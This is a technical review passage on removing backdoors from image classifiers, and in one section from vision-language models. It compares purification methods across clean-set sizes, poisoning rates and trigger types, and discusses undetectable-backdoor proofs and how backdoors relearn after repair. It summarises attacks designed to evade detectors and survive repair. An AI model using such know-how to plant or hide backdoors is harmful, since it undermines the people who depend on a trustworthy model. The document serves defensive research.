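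A network with 11 million weights can fit ten images in countless ways, many of which reduce its accuracy on other images. Karim and colleagues plotted the features of a network with a Trojan backdoor before and after repairing it with NFT, their mask-learning method, using one image from each of the ten classes and no regulariser. The repair broke up the cluster of triggered images, as intended, but also moved the clean classes closer together. The network had overfitted the ten images, and it confuses classes more often when there is less space between them.

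This kind of damage occurs even in networks without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning on such networks and varied the size of the clean set. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when they used 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when they used all of it.

A trigger search has a different problem, which is that it can overfit a small set of clean images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a search for a single perturbation to apply to all images can adjust 3,072 numbers. A perturbation that misleads the network on 5,000 images probably exploits something general, such as the backdoor, but one that misleads it on ten may only exploit peculiarities of those ten, and training against it may not affect the real trigger.

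Chai and Chen tested three searching methods on a BadNets network with an ASR of 97.90% and an accuracy of 87.83%. Each cell gives the ASR after the repair, then the accuracy:

| Clean images | I-BAU | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.26%, 86.41% | 10.18%, 85.56% | 10.46%, 86.94% |
| 500 | 35.61%, 84.88% | 11.15%, 83.39% | 12.11%, 83.56% |
| 200 | 83.89%, 82.38% | 11.53%, 83.52% | 10.90%, 84.26% |
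| 100 | 97.82%, 78.80% | 11.42%, 81.48% | 11.10%, 83.57% |
| 50 | 98.92%, 73.84% | 11.21%, 81.09% | 11.42%, 80.46% |
| 10 | 97.33%, 60.18% | 32.83%, 60.35% | 8.98%, 76.46% |

An ASR of about 10% is a complete success for the defense here. Chai and Chen expect that figure from a network without a backdoor, so they apparently include triggered images that already belong to the target class in the ASR.

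I-BAU already fails with 200 clean images, while AWM still works with ten. Both methods search for a single perturbation that applies to all the images, so having too few images for the search cannot fully explain I-BAU's failure. Chai and Chen attribute it to I-BAU's repair step, which fine-tunes all the weights and can destroy useful information when there are few images. Their explanation fits the drop in accuracy better than the backdoor's survival.

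AWM also has limits when clean images are scarce. On a small VGG network with a nearly invisible trigger, the attack success rate after AWM rose from 12.88% with 5,000 images to 45.36% with 50.

### Ten images or a hundred

Karim and colleagues compared NFT with AWM and FT-SAM on three attacks, using 10 and 100 CIFAR-10 images. Before the repair, all three networks had an ASR of at least 98% and an accuracy of about 92%. Each cell again gives the ASR, then the accuracy:

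| Attack | Images | AWM | FT-SAM | NFT without regulariser | NFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 10 | 86.74%, 55.73% | 8.35%, 73.49% | 5.67%, 76.74% | 4.83%, 80.51% |
| Dynamic | 100 | 9.16%, 85.33% | 5.72%, 84.70% | 1.36%, 82.21% | 1.72%, 90.08% |
| WaNet | 10 | 83.01%, 62.21% | 9.35%, 75.98% | 4.18%, 76.72% | 4.41%, 83.58% |
| WaNet | 100 | 7.23%, 84.38% | 5.56%, 86.63% | 3.02%, 83.31% | 2.96%, 89.15% |
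| LIRA | 10 | 91.45%, 66.64% | 11.83%, 72.40% | 4.83%, 74.58% | 5.18%, 82.72% |
| LIRA | 100 | 10.83%, 85.87% | 4.85%, 88.82% | 2.32%, 83.61% | 2.04%, 89.34% |

With ten images, NFT nearly eliminates the dynamic attack, but accuracy on ordinary images falls from 92.52% to 80.51%. That loss may be acceptable in an emergency, but few users would consider the network repaired.

The regulariser adds about 6 points of accuracy on average at both sizes and hardly changes the ASR. It matters much less with 500 images, where Karim and colleagues made it ten times weaker and lost only another 0.3 points. Overfitting seems to become a minor problem somewhere between 100 and 500 images, although the two tests cover different sets of attacks.

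With ten images, FT-SAM, which adjusts every weight, lost 16 to 20 points of accuracy, while NFT, which learns one mask per neuron, lost 9 to 12. Adjusting a few thousand masks leaves less room for overfitting than adjusting millions of weights. But using few masks does not by itself prevent a large loss of accuracy, since ANP also learns one per neuron and lost 27 points in Chai and Chen's test.

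In a separate test on the dynamic attack, increasing the number of images from ten to 50 raised NFT's accuracy from 83.10% to 89.90%. Going from 50 to 250 added less than a point. A defender with one image per class would probably gain more by finding four more per class than by looking for a better method.

The number of images per class seems to matter more than the total. One-shot purification uses one image per class, which comes to 43 images on GTSRB, 200 on Tiny ImageNet and 1,000 on ImageNet. Against the Trojan attack, NFT left ASRs of 7.31%, 11.26% and 14.65% on these datasets, and accuracy fell by 10 to 11 points on each. FT-SAM left ASRs of 17.45%, 32.62% and 41.83%. Purification was no easier with 1,000 ImageNet images than with ten CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because the network has to distinguish 1,000 classes.

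At least some of the figures reported for competing methods are probably wrong, because the same pair, an ASR of 5.72% and an accuracy of 84.70%, appears for three different methods. The table above gives it for FT-SAM with 100 images. The supplement to the same paper gives it for RNP, also with 100 images against the dynamic attack, and the FIP paper by Karim and colleagues gives it for ANP with 250 images against BadNets. The RNP and ANP results also share three other ASRs.

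NFT's own one-shot results on the dynamic attack also vary, from 4.83% and 80.51% in the main paper to 6.91% and 83.10% in the supplement. A different choice of ten images could explain this, and a defender has only one set to work with.

### Why AWM's results differ so much

AWM was built for one-shot use, yet in Karim and colleagues' comparison it left most of the backdoor in place and ruined the network's accuracy. In Chai and Chen's own one-shot tests on ResNet-18, it left attack success rates (ASRs) between 8.66% and 10.68% for five attacks, with accuracies between 69.94% and 78.26%. Karim and colleagues leave target-class images out of the ASR, as their near-zero results show, so Chai and Chen's ASRs would be lower if calculated the same way. For BadNets, 8.98% would become roughly 1% to 2%.

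Both papers report results for the WaNet attack. Chai and Chen report one-shot ASRs of 7.49% and 8.92% on two lightweight networks, while Karim and colleagues report 83.01% on a ResNet. Both poisoned 10% of the training data for this attack, so the poisoning rate does not explain the gap. Karim and colleagues used the same limit on the perturbation but a mask penalty ten times weaker. When Chai and Chen removed this penalty entirely, however, the one-shot ASR stayed below 22% for all five attacks.

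Data augmentation may explain why the two papers got different results for AWM with ten images. Chai and Chen randomly flipped and cropped their images. With the usual 4-pixel margin, this gives 162 versions of each image, or 1,620 in all. Karim and colleagues say that strong augmentation makes no sense for AWM, and they do not mention flips or crops for it, so they may have run it on ten unaltered images. AWM worked in both papers with 100 images, which fits this explanation. The difference in architecture could also have contributed.

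NFT's lead over AWM is much smaller when each method is judged by the results in its own paper. Both methods removed most of the backdoor with ten images. Accuracy fell by an average of 10 points with NFT and 13 with AWM, though the two papers tested different attacks and slightly different networks. The one-shot results therefore show that trigger search can fail badly with ten images in some set-ups, but not that it fails in general.

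Either loss is hard to justify for a network that may have no backdoor. Karim and colleagues tested one-shot purification only on backdoored networks. If clean networks also lose 10 points of accuracy and one downloaded network in 20 has a backdoor, repairing them all is worthwhile only if a working backdoor does at least as much harm as a 10-point loss in each of 20 networks. One-shot purification makes more sense when the defender already has good reason to suspect the network.

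### Clean images of the wrong kind

A defender who downloads a network may find plenty of images, but not from the original collection. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, kept the clean set at 5% of the training data and varied where it came from. They compared:

- seen images, which the network had trained on (chosen with perfect knowledge of which ones were poisoned)
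- reserved images, which they had set aside from the same collection before training
- reserved images with altered brightness
- synthetic images from generative models
- external images, taken from ImageNet and shrunk to CIFAR-10's size

Seen images preserved accuracy best with every method, but they did not always remove the backdoor best. Plain fine-tuning did poorly against the Blended attack with seen images and better with unseen ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that unseen images push the weights further from their original values, which plain fine-tuning on seen images often fails to do.

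The cost of unfamiliar images is accuracy. These are the accuracies after repairing a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor. The last column uses a correction that Wei and colleagues call guided input calibration:

| Method | Reserved | Synthetic | External | External, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 88.72% | 86.19% | 76.42% | 85.06% |
| FST | 86.53% | 85.04% | 77.55% | 84.35% |
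| FT-SAM | 90.20% | 87.82% | 79.66% | 86.99% |
| SAU | 86.79% | 88.50% | 79.87% | 83.98% |
| ANP | 89.03% | 88.44% | 82.74% | 86.48% |

The ASR never exceeded 3.23%, so a defender looking only at the ASR would see no problem with the external images. Fine-tuning lost 12.3 points when external images replaced reserved ones, while ANP lost 6.3. Wei and colleagues attribute ANP's smaller loss to the fact that it changes the network less. NFT, which they did not test, also leaves the weights frozen, so it might lose less than fine-tuning too.

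The mismatch can do far more harm on a harder task. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images left accuracy between 15% and 22% for three attacks. Calibration raised it to between 40% and 45%, still well below the about 56% that networks in the same benchmark reach before repair.

Calibration changes the images before the defender uses them. It learns a small adjustment for each image that makes the backdoored network more confident of the correct label:

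$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\, f_\theta(g(x_i))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert g(x_i)-x_i\rVert_\infty\le 0.1$$

Here $g(x_i)$ is the adjusted image, and the limit means no pixel value changes by more than 0.1. This search lowers the loss, whereas I-BAU's raises it. The idea is that the network is most confident about images like those it trained on, so raising its confidence should make an unfamiliar image more like them.

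If the backdoor's target class is "aeroplane", the easiest way to make the network more confident in its classification of an aeroplane image may be to add something like the trigger. Fine-tuning on the adjusted image with its correct label would then reinforce the backdoor. Wei and colleagues limit the adjustment partly for this reason, and they report that the adjusted images do not resemble poisoned ones.

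Their theorem does not rule the problem out. For two classes, it takes a training image $x'$ about which the network is exactly as confident as it is about $g(x)$, and shows that

$$\lVert\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\rVert^2\;\le\;4M^2-\frac{4}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\Big(\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^2$$

where $\phi$ gives an image's features, $M$ is their greatest possible length, $W$ holds the last layer's weights and $p$ is the probability of class 1. The bound uses only the equal confidence and the limit on length. It therefore holds just as well when $x'$ is a poisoned image that the network confidently assigns to the target class.

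In practice, the effect on the ASR was small. With external images, calibration raised FST's ASR from 0.29% to 1.02% and lowered fine-tuning's from 1.67% to 1.14%. The gain in accuracy easily outweighs the rise in FST's ASR, at least for BadNets. But all these tests used thousands of images, and a real defender may have only a few external ones.

### Measuring neurons instead of training them

Few-shot Shapley pruning uses the images to score neurons instead of training on them, which should reduce the risk of overfitting. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the ASR when only the neurons in the set $S$ are active. The value of neuron $k$ is the average increase in the ASR when it joins the neurons that came before it in a random order:

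$$\varphi_k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{order}}\big[v(S_k\cup\{k\})-v(S_k)\big]$$

where $S_k$ contains the neurons ahead of $k$. The defender prunes the neurons with the highest values.

Averaging each neuron's effect over random orders of adding neurons helps when neurons can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two neurons can carry the backdoor alone. Removing just one leaves the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, so both would appear harmless in a test that removes neurons one at a time. When neurons are added in random order, whichever of the two comes first raises the ASR from 0% to 100%. Each comes first half the time, so each gets a value of 50 points.

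Calculating the values exactly would require evaluating every possible set of neurons, so the defender has to estimate them from a sample of neuron orderings. A more basic problem is that measuring $v(S)$ requires a trigger, which the defender has to reconstruct. The method works with few images by relying on a trigger search, so its scores are only as good as the trigger the search finds.

### Doing without a clean set

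CLP needs no images, but it relies on backdoor channels having unusually large weights. After CLP, the average attack success rate was 2.8% in one paper and 78% in another. This gap is consistent with Wei and colleagues' report that data-free methods often perform poorly on other architectures and against more sophisticated attacks.

*Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines data-free purification with shrinking the network. This can work only if the backdoor depends on parts that a smaller network doesn't need. Shrinking a network can also activate a dormant backdoor, like the one Yang and colleagues tested.

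*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) avoids the need for a separate clean set by purifying the training data and then fine-tuning. The defender must instead have the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a network usually lacks. The method is better suited to a company that trained its own network on images from the internet.

The filtering also has to be very accurate. When Xu and colleagues trained networks with just ten Blended images in the CIFAR-10 training set, the ASR was 11–16%, compared with 2–3% without any. Preserving an existing backdoor may take even fewer. Even perfect filtering leaves the defender with images the network has already seen, which worked poorly when Wei and colleagues used them to fine-tune a network with a Blended backdoor.

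### Damage that a small clean set hides

A network that classifies ten out of ten images correctly could still have an accuracy as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A one-shot defender can learn even less from ten images, because they are also the training set and so can't be used to decide when to stop training. Even with 100 held-out test images, the measured accuracy of a network that is right 90% of the time is typically off by about 3 percentage points.

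A small clean sample may contain no examples of a rare class. If a class makes up 0.5% of the data, a random sample of 100 images has a 61% chance of containing none of it. When the class is missing, the clean loss has no term that protects it, and no test on the same sample can show that the network has stopped recognising it. Choosing one image per class avoids this, but one photograph of a truck from the front gives little information about how trucks look from the side.

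Settings also matter more when there are few clean images to choose them with. When Chai and Chen removed AWM's limit on the size of the perturbation, accuracy on the BadNets network fell by 1.4 points with 200 clean images and by 10.4 points with ten. On the Trojan Watermark network, it fell by 0.1 points with 200 images and by 19 points with ten.

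## Strong attacks

Papers on purification call an attack strong for several reasons. The attacker may have poisoned a large share of the training data or a tiny one, hidden the trigger from people, varied it from image to image, built it from high-level features, left every label correct, or designed the attack to evade a particular defence. These choices weaken different defences. For example, warping the image invisibly defeats a search for a fixed patch but should not affect a defence that only fine-tunes the network.

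### High and low poisoning rates

A higher poisoning rate gives the network more examples of the backdoor, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes the backdoor harder to remove. Karim and colleagues write that ANP and AWM, which both use an adversarial search, work well at rates around 5% but get worse above 10%. Their main tests all use 10%, so those tests don't show this trend. I-BAU shows no such trend in the reruns by Abad and colleagues, where its average ASR on CIFAR-100 stayed between 24.6% and 26.2% as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%.

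Plain fine-tuning removes backdoors more easily when the poisoning rate is high. Min and colleagues found that at low rates, the features of triggered images overlap with those of genuine target-class images. Training on clean images keeps the genuine images in the target class, so the triggered ones stay there too.

Low rates can hurt searching methods too. These are the ASRs that Min and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, where FT-SAM is their simplified version:

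| Attack | Rate | Before | ANP | I-BAU | FT-SAM | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 99.99% | 0.52% | 1.84% | 2.99% | 0.00% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 12.12% | 10.01% | 43.04% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 5% | 99.76% | 5.31% | 43.51% | 40.80% | 3.07% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46% | 7.92% | 15.73% | 29.32% | 0.06% |
| SIG | 5% | 99.42% | 1.89% | 84.97% | 1.96% | 0.02% |
| SIG | 0.5% | 93.76% | 1.44% | 37.80% | 61.93% | 0.01% |
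| Label-consistent | 5% | 99.97% | 4.77% | 42.27% | 19.34% | 0.68% |
| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 98.17% | 81.94% | 84.37% | 1.71% |

At the lower rate, all three older methods do worse on BadNets and the label-consistent attack, but I-BAU and FT-SAM do better on Blended. FST's results hardly change, which fits the explanation, because FST forces the features to move whether or not they overlap. FST also worked well against attacks on Tiny ImageNet with a transformer network, where its average ASR over three attacks was 0.19%, compared with 70.02% for I-BAU and 58.47% for FT-SAM. But accuracy fell from 85.22% to 79.67%, a much larger loss than on CIFAR-10.

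A low rate can also simply produce a weak attack. At 0.5%, WaNet's ASR was only 16.56% before any repair.

### Invisible and changing triggers

These triggers should mainly hinder defenders who try to reconstruct a fixed pattern, since a defender who doesn't search for the trigger doesn't need to know what it looks like. Neural Cleanse, which relies on reconstruction, found the target class of WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors barely more often than chance.

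The results only partly fit this logic. Against four attacks with barely visible triggers (WaNet, SSBA, LIRA and BPP), Karim and colleagues measured attack success rates (ASRs) of 1.5% to 5.0% after NFT and 6.1% to 12.5% after AWM. They suggest that AWM's perturbations approximate such triggers poorly. But AWM left ASRs of 5.5% to 7% on BadNets, Blended and the Trojan attacks, so invisibility seems to explain little of the gap. In the same tests, I-BAU, which searches for a single perturbation, reduced the ASR of Input-Aware to 1.78%. Wei and colleagues, however, measured 63.36% after using I-BAU against that attack.

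Simple methods remove WaNet backdoors fairly easily. Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as cleared when the ASR is 5% or less. On networks trained with BackdoorBench's usual schedule for WaNet, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD cleared it in 21 of 24 runs. With a learning rate that fell normally, the backdoor took hold more reliably, in all 11 networks instead of 8, but the same methods still cleared it in all 33 runs.

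### Feature-space triggers

Attacks that change an image's style or content are harder for most methods. These are the ASRs that Karim and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 for the composite attack (CBA), which combines features of two ordinary images, and the deep feature-space attack (FBA), which changes an image's style:

| Method | Search? | CBA | FBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 93.20% | 100% |
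| RNP | No | 17.72% | 9.48% |
| NFT | No | 21.60% | 6.21% |
| ANP | Yes | 27.80% | 7.95% |
| AWM | Yes | 36.12% | 10.66% |
| FT-SAM | No | 38.81% | 22.31% |
| I-BAU | Yes | 45.11% | 66.70% |

Success against these attacks seems to depend more on what a method changes than on whether it searches for the trigger. The four methods that prune or mask do better on both attacks than the two that adjust all the weights. I-BAU is also at a disadvantage because it looks for one small change to the pixels, which is very different from a change of style. ANP disturbs neurons instead, so it makes no assumption about the form of the trigger. I-BAU's 66.70% should be treated with caution because the FIP paper gives 16.70% for the same test.

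No method comes close to removing the composite attack. Its trigger consists of features that the network also needs for ordinary images, so a defender with only clean images has little reason to suppress the neurons that detect them. Searching for a small perturbation doesn't help much either, because it can't easily imitate half of another photograph.

### Correct labels

Correct labels help the attacker evade someone who inspects the training data, but purification happens after training, when the labels no longer matter directly. In Karim and colleagues' tests, which used a high poisoning rate, all six methods reduced the success rate of SIG to below 5% and that of the label-consistent attack to below 7%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the label-consistent attack survived almost every method in Min and colleagues' table except FST. Correct labels and a low poisoning rate together seem to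 make the attack hard to remove. Every poisoned image belongs to the target class, so the network can learn the trigger together with that class's own features, and training on few poisoned images does less to separate them.

Narcissus, a newer clean-label attack whose trigger the attacker optimises in advance, was difficult for a wider range of defences to counter. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the methods that reduced its ASR most also cut accuracy to below 10%. It also evaded three detectors that reconstruct triggers (Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN).

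### What later reruns found

The tests by Karim and colleagues and by Min and colleagues suggest that good search-free methods can handle most strong attacks. Simpler methods did much worse in later reruns. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests at a 10% poisoning rate, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD removed BadNets in all 33 runs but removed four other attacks in only 1 of 69. The four were Blended, LF, FTrojanNN (which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies) and Refool (which adds a faint reflection).

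All four triggers spread over the whole picture, while BadNets uses a small patch. This difference can't fully explain the failures, because WaNet also changes the whole picture and the same methods usually remove it. Min and colleagues' explanation, a low poisoning rate, doesn't account for them either, because they found that fine-tuning worked on Blended at a rate of 10%.

ANP cleared the backdoor in at least half of its runs against each of the four attacks, though ANP's threshold in the benchmark was chosen using the ASR. Neural Cleanse did so against LF and FTrojanNN but not against Blended or Refool. Searching the neurons therefore seems to work better on these attacks than the basic search-free methods. Xu and colleagues did not test NFT, FST or D3, the search-free methods with the best published results on Blended.

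Larger datasets are harder both for defences that search for the trigger and for those that don't. Abad and colleagues tested two purification methods, I-BAU with a search and NAD without one. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU left average accuracy near 39%, even on unattacked networks. NAD kept it between about 62% and 68% but left average ASRs of 20% to 33%. On ImageNet, both methods severely reduced accuracy on every architecture. Only Metasift worked well there, keeping accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% with an ASR of at most 1%. It selects clean examples from the training data before training starts, so it can't help someone who has only the finished network.

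### Where the disagreement comes from

The strength of the fine-tuning explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned gently, which lowered the accuracy of the clean twins from the Blended recipe by only 0.20 points. Min and colleagues used learning rates that lowered accuracy to around 92%, typically a loss of two or three points, so their fine-tuning probably moved the weights much further.

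The ranking of defences also depends on how success is measured. Xu and colleagues count runs with an ASR below a cut-off, while Karim and colleagues average the fall in ASR. By the 5% cut-off, NFT succeeds against 11 of Karim and colleagues' 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM 10, I-BAU 9, ANP 8, RNP 5 and AWM only 1. AWM nevertheless has a larger average fall in ASR than I-BAU, because it leaves most attacks with an ASR between 5% and 13%, whereas I-BAU does well on most attacks but fails badly on the two feature-space ones.

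Different settings probably explain the most striking contradiction. On ImageNet, Karim and colleagues report that I-BAU lowered accuracy from about 74% to between 66% and 70%, while Abad and colleagues found accuracy near zero. The first group changed I-BAU's number of passes for each dataset, and the second kept the official code's default settings. NFT's own ImageNet results, with ASRs between 2.06% and 4.71% and an average accuracy loss of 2.84 points, also come from tuned settings, so they show what the method can do on a large dataset but not what a defender would get on the first attempt.

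Average ASRs at different poisoning rates can also cover different attacks. NAD's average on CIFAR-100 was about 33% at a 1% poisoning rate and 20.5% at 5%. The 5% average leaves out Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks, because a clean-label attack can poison only images of the target class, and each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the dataset. Some of the drop may therefore come from leaving out Narcissus rather than from the higher poisoning rate.

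### Attackers who anticipate the defence

An attacker who knows which defence will be used can design the backdoor to survive it. The pruning-aware attack on Fine-Pruning was an early example. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the 183 defences they reviewed considered such an attacker. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

Min and colleagues tested FST against Adaptive-Blend, which poisons only 0.3% of the training set. It also adds images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that triggered images don't form a separate cluster. These are the ASRs:

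| Dataset | Before | ANP | I-BAU | FT-SAM | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.03% | 3.85% | 15.49% | 42.25% | 1.37% |
| GTSRB | 92.43% | 25.50% | 0.25% | 60.79% | 0.68% |

Adaptive-Blend is a demanding test, but its designers were trying to defeat defences that look for separate clusters. An attacker targeting FST would instead look for a backdoor that survives changes to the last layer. Min and colleagues call Adaptive-Blend an equally powerful adaptive attack against FST, which seems too generous to their own method.

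Two attacks from 2026 pass Neural Cleanse's outlier test. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports attack success rates of 98.27%, 72.44% and 97.56% on small versions of three image datasets. The anomaly index stayed below Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2 on all three. Twenty people who knew what to look for did no better than chance at picking the poisoned image out of five. Xiang and colleagues did not try to repair the networks, however, and passing the outlier test doesn't show that a backdoor would survive repair, since Neural Cleanse has sometimes repaired networks whose backdoors its outlier test had missed.

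*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) tests the other attack on 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all of them. The average ASR was 93% before repair. It was still 88% after pruning, 82% after clipping extreme weights and 83% after adding random noise to the weights, with each repair limited to a 5% loss of accuracy.

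These figures may overstate the backdoor's durability. The same triggered images also fooled the clean networks 53% of the time on average, and 96% in one case. A perfect repair would therefore leave an average ASR of about 53%. The attack also works only on images from one source class, and Neural Cleanse handles such attacks poorly. Eggen and colleagues fine-tuned for only five passes and accept that enough fine-tuning would remove the backdoor. They did not test any of the newer search-free methods.

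### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two constructions that rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The first works for any model and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoor activates only for inputs that carry a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find a trigger, so no efficient search can succeed. But a defender purifying the model can also read its weights, and Eggen and colleagues note that the signature check is easy to find there.

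The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. But the proof covers only models built on random features, such as networks whose single hidden layer has random weights that training never changes. Eggen and colleagues designed their attack to resemble this construction in modern networks, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

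Ordinary poisoning gives the attacker less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels of poisoned data cannot be cryptographically hard to reconstruct. Let $V(x)=1$ if $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample $S$ with $V$ and trains a network on it. Let $B$ report whether the backdoor fires. Then

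$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x)$$

is itself a working trigger detector. If the trained network ignores at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires wrongly on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, $h_S$ is wrong on at most $\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$ of all inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and get the same kind of detector. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's own training could not have taught it to the network.

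This removes one theoretical objection to trigger search but doesn't show that a search will work. The defender in the proof has examples correctly marked as triggered or not, whereas a defender doing purification normally has only clean images. The proof also excludes attackers who alter the weights directly or optimise the poisoned images, as in some clean-label attacks. Kaneko treats reconstructing the trigger rule, detecting a backdoor and removing one as separate problems, and proves a result only for the first.

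### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, in some cases, a backdoor can be removed even if nobody can detect it. They compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from program self-correction. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, then uses it again to add the two results. All three calls are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

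To apply this to a model, Goldwasser and colleagues require the repaired model to be practically the same as one drawn from a "canonical" distribution of clean models, which the defender defines without using the suspect model. The attacker's choices then have almost no influence on the result. They prove that this is possible when the true labels are close to one of three kinds of function:

- *Fourier-heavy functions.* The inputs are strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, all equally likely. Any function on them is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and it is Fourier-heavy if every non-zero weight has at least a certain size $\tau$. Functions that depend on only a few inputs and shallow decision trees are examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough, its errors can't hide such large weights. The defender queries the model to find out which products matter, discards it, and estimates their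 weights from clean samples.
- *Linear functions.* To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line with it, asks the model about both, and extends the line to $x^*$. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so an attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs will rarely have corrupted these. The defender repeats this and takes the median.
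- *Polynomials of low degree.* A similar method works, but errors grow much faster.

The first method produces a new model, while the other two clean one answer at a time. The basic linear method needs no labelled examples, and its number of queries does not depend on $n$, the number of input values. However, it guarantees an answer within $\delta$ only if the suspect model is already within $\delta/(20n)$ on nearly all inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the model's error would have to be about 61,000 times smaller than the error the defender is willing to accept.

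These proofs do not guarantee that fine-tuning, pruning or masking works. Photographs are not uniformly distributed over all possible pixel values, and there is no proof that their labels are close to any of these functions. The proven methods also either discard the suspect model or query it at random points that the attacker could not have predicted. NFT, by contrast, scales the attacker's weights, and FST starts most of the network from them, so the attacker's choices can still influence the result.

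The theorems show that backdoors can in principle be removed without a trigger search or even a detector. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee removal for every possible data distribution. A guarantee for image classifiers would therefore have to start from an assumption about how photographs relate to their labels.

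## Whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero shows that the trigger doesn't currently work, but the network may still retain what it learned about the trigger. A working backdoor needs features that respond to the trigger and a route from those features to the target class. Blocking the route is enough to lower the ASR, even if the features remain, and a small later change to the weights might reopen it.

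Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example from models that describe images in words, in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They identified a few directions in weight space that carried the backdoor, and removing them cut the ASR to 0% for all six attacks tested. As a check, they left those directions in place and instead removed the same number of directions most typical of ordinary training. The ASR also fell to 0% for two attacks, WaNet and SSBA. Most of the backdoor was presumably still in the weights, but the removal had taken away something it needed to work.

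### Relearning as a measurement

Min and colleagues (2024) tested whether purified networks keep traces of a backdoor by measuring how easily they relearn it. They retrained purified CIFAR-10 networks for five passes on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They used so few triggered images because a few more can teach the backdoor even to a clean network. If a purified network reaches a high ASR and a clean network retrained the same way does not, the purified network probably kept some of the backdoor.

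These are the average ASRs over four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent), at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Network | Search? | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never poisoned | – | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | Real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | Yes | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | Yes | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| BTI-DBF | Yes | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FT-SAM | No | 3.0% | 87.3% |
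| FST | No | 0.7% | 93.9% |

FST, which several of the same researchers had proposed a year earlier, looked as good as a clean network before relearning but was among the worst methods afterwards. ASR after relearning averaged about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST across all the networks and datasets in the main tests.

The backdoor did not always come back. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a network attacked with Blended and repaired with ANP had an ASR of only 0.82% after relearning, lower than the clean network's 2.77%. On two larger architectures, FT-SAM kept the ASR of the label-consistent attack to 18% and 12%. But these were exceptions, and a defender could not have told from the ordinary ASR which repairs would last.

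The clean network is a useful but imperfect control because it never went through purification. FST, for instance, starts from a random last layer, which might make any network learn new associations faster. Running each defence on the clean network before the relearning test would show whether purification itself has this effect.

The comparison also makes exact purification look slightly better than it is, because training on the real trigger should make that trigger harder to teach again even if some of the old features survive. On Blended, the exactly purified network ended at 4.93%, below the clean network's 8.12%. The training may have made the network resistant to relearning the backdoor as well as removing it.

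### The path back to the backdoored network

To find out why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the backdoored and purified weights along a straight line, as Wei and colleagues did for plain fine-tuning. The mixture is the backdoored network at $t=0$ and the purified one at $t=1$. With most methods, the ASR was above 20% by the time $t$ fell below 0.5. With exact purification, it was still 2% or less at that point and rose only when $t$ fell below about 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored network. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed along the line, so a defender who watches only accuracy cannot tell how close the network is to the backdoor.

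Min and colleagues conclude that most methods stop too early, at a point where the ASR is low but a few steps of retraining can restore the backdoor. If a backdoor always returned at the same distance from the original weights, a network whose backdoor returns at $t=0.2$ would be two and a half times as far from those weights as one whose backdoor returns at $t=0.5$.

However, the distance at which a backdoor returns probably depends on the direction in which the weights have moved. FST pushes the last layer well away from its original weights, but the backdoors still came back. Keeping a backdoor from returning seems to require moving the weights in a direction that affects it, and clean images give little information about which direction that is.

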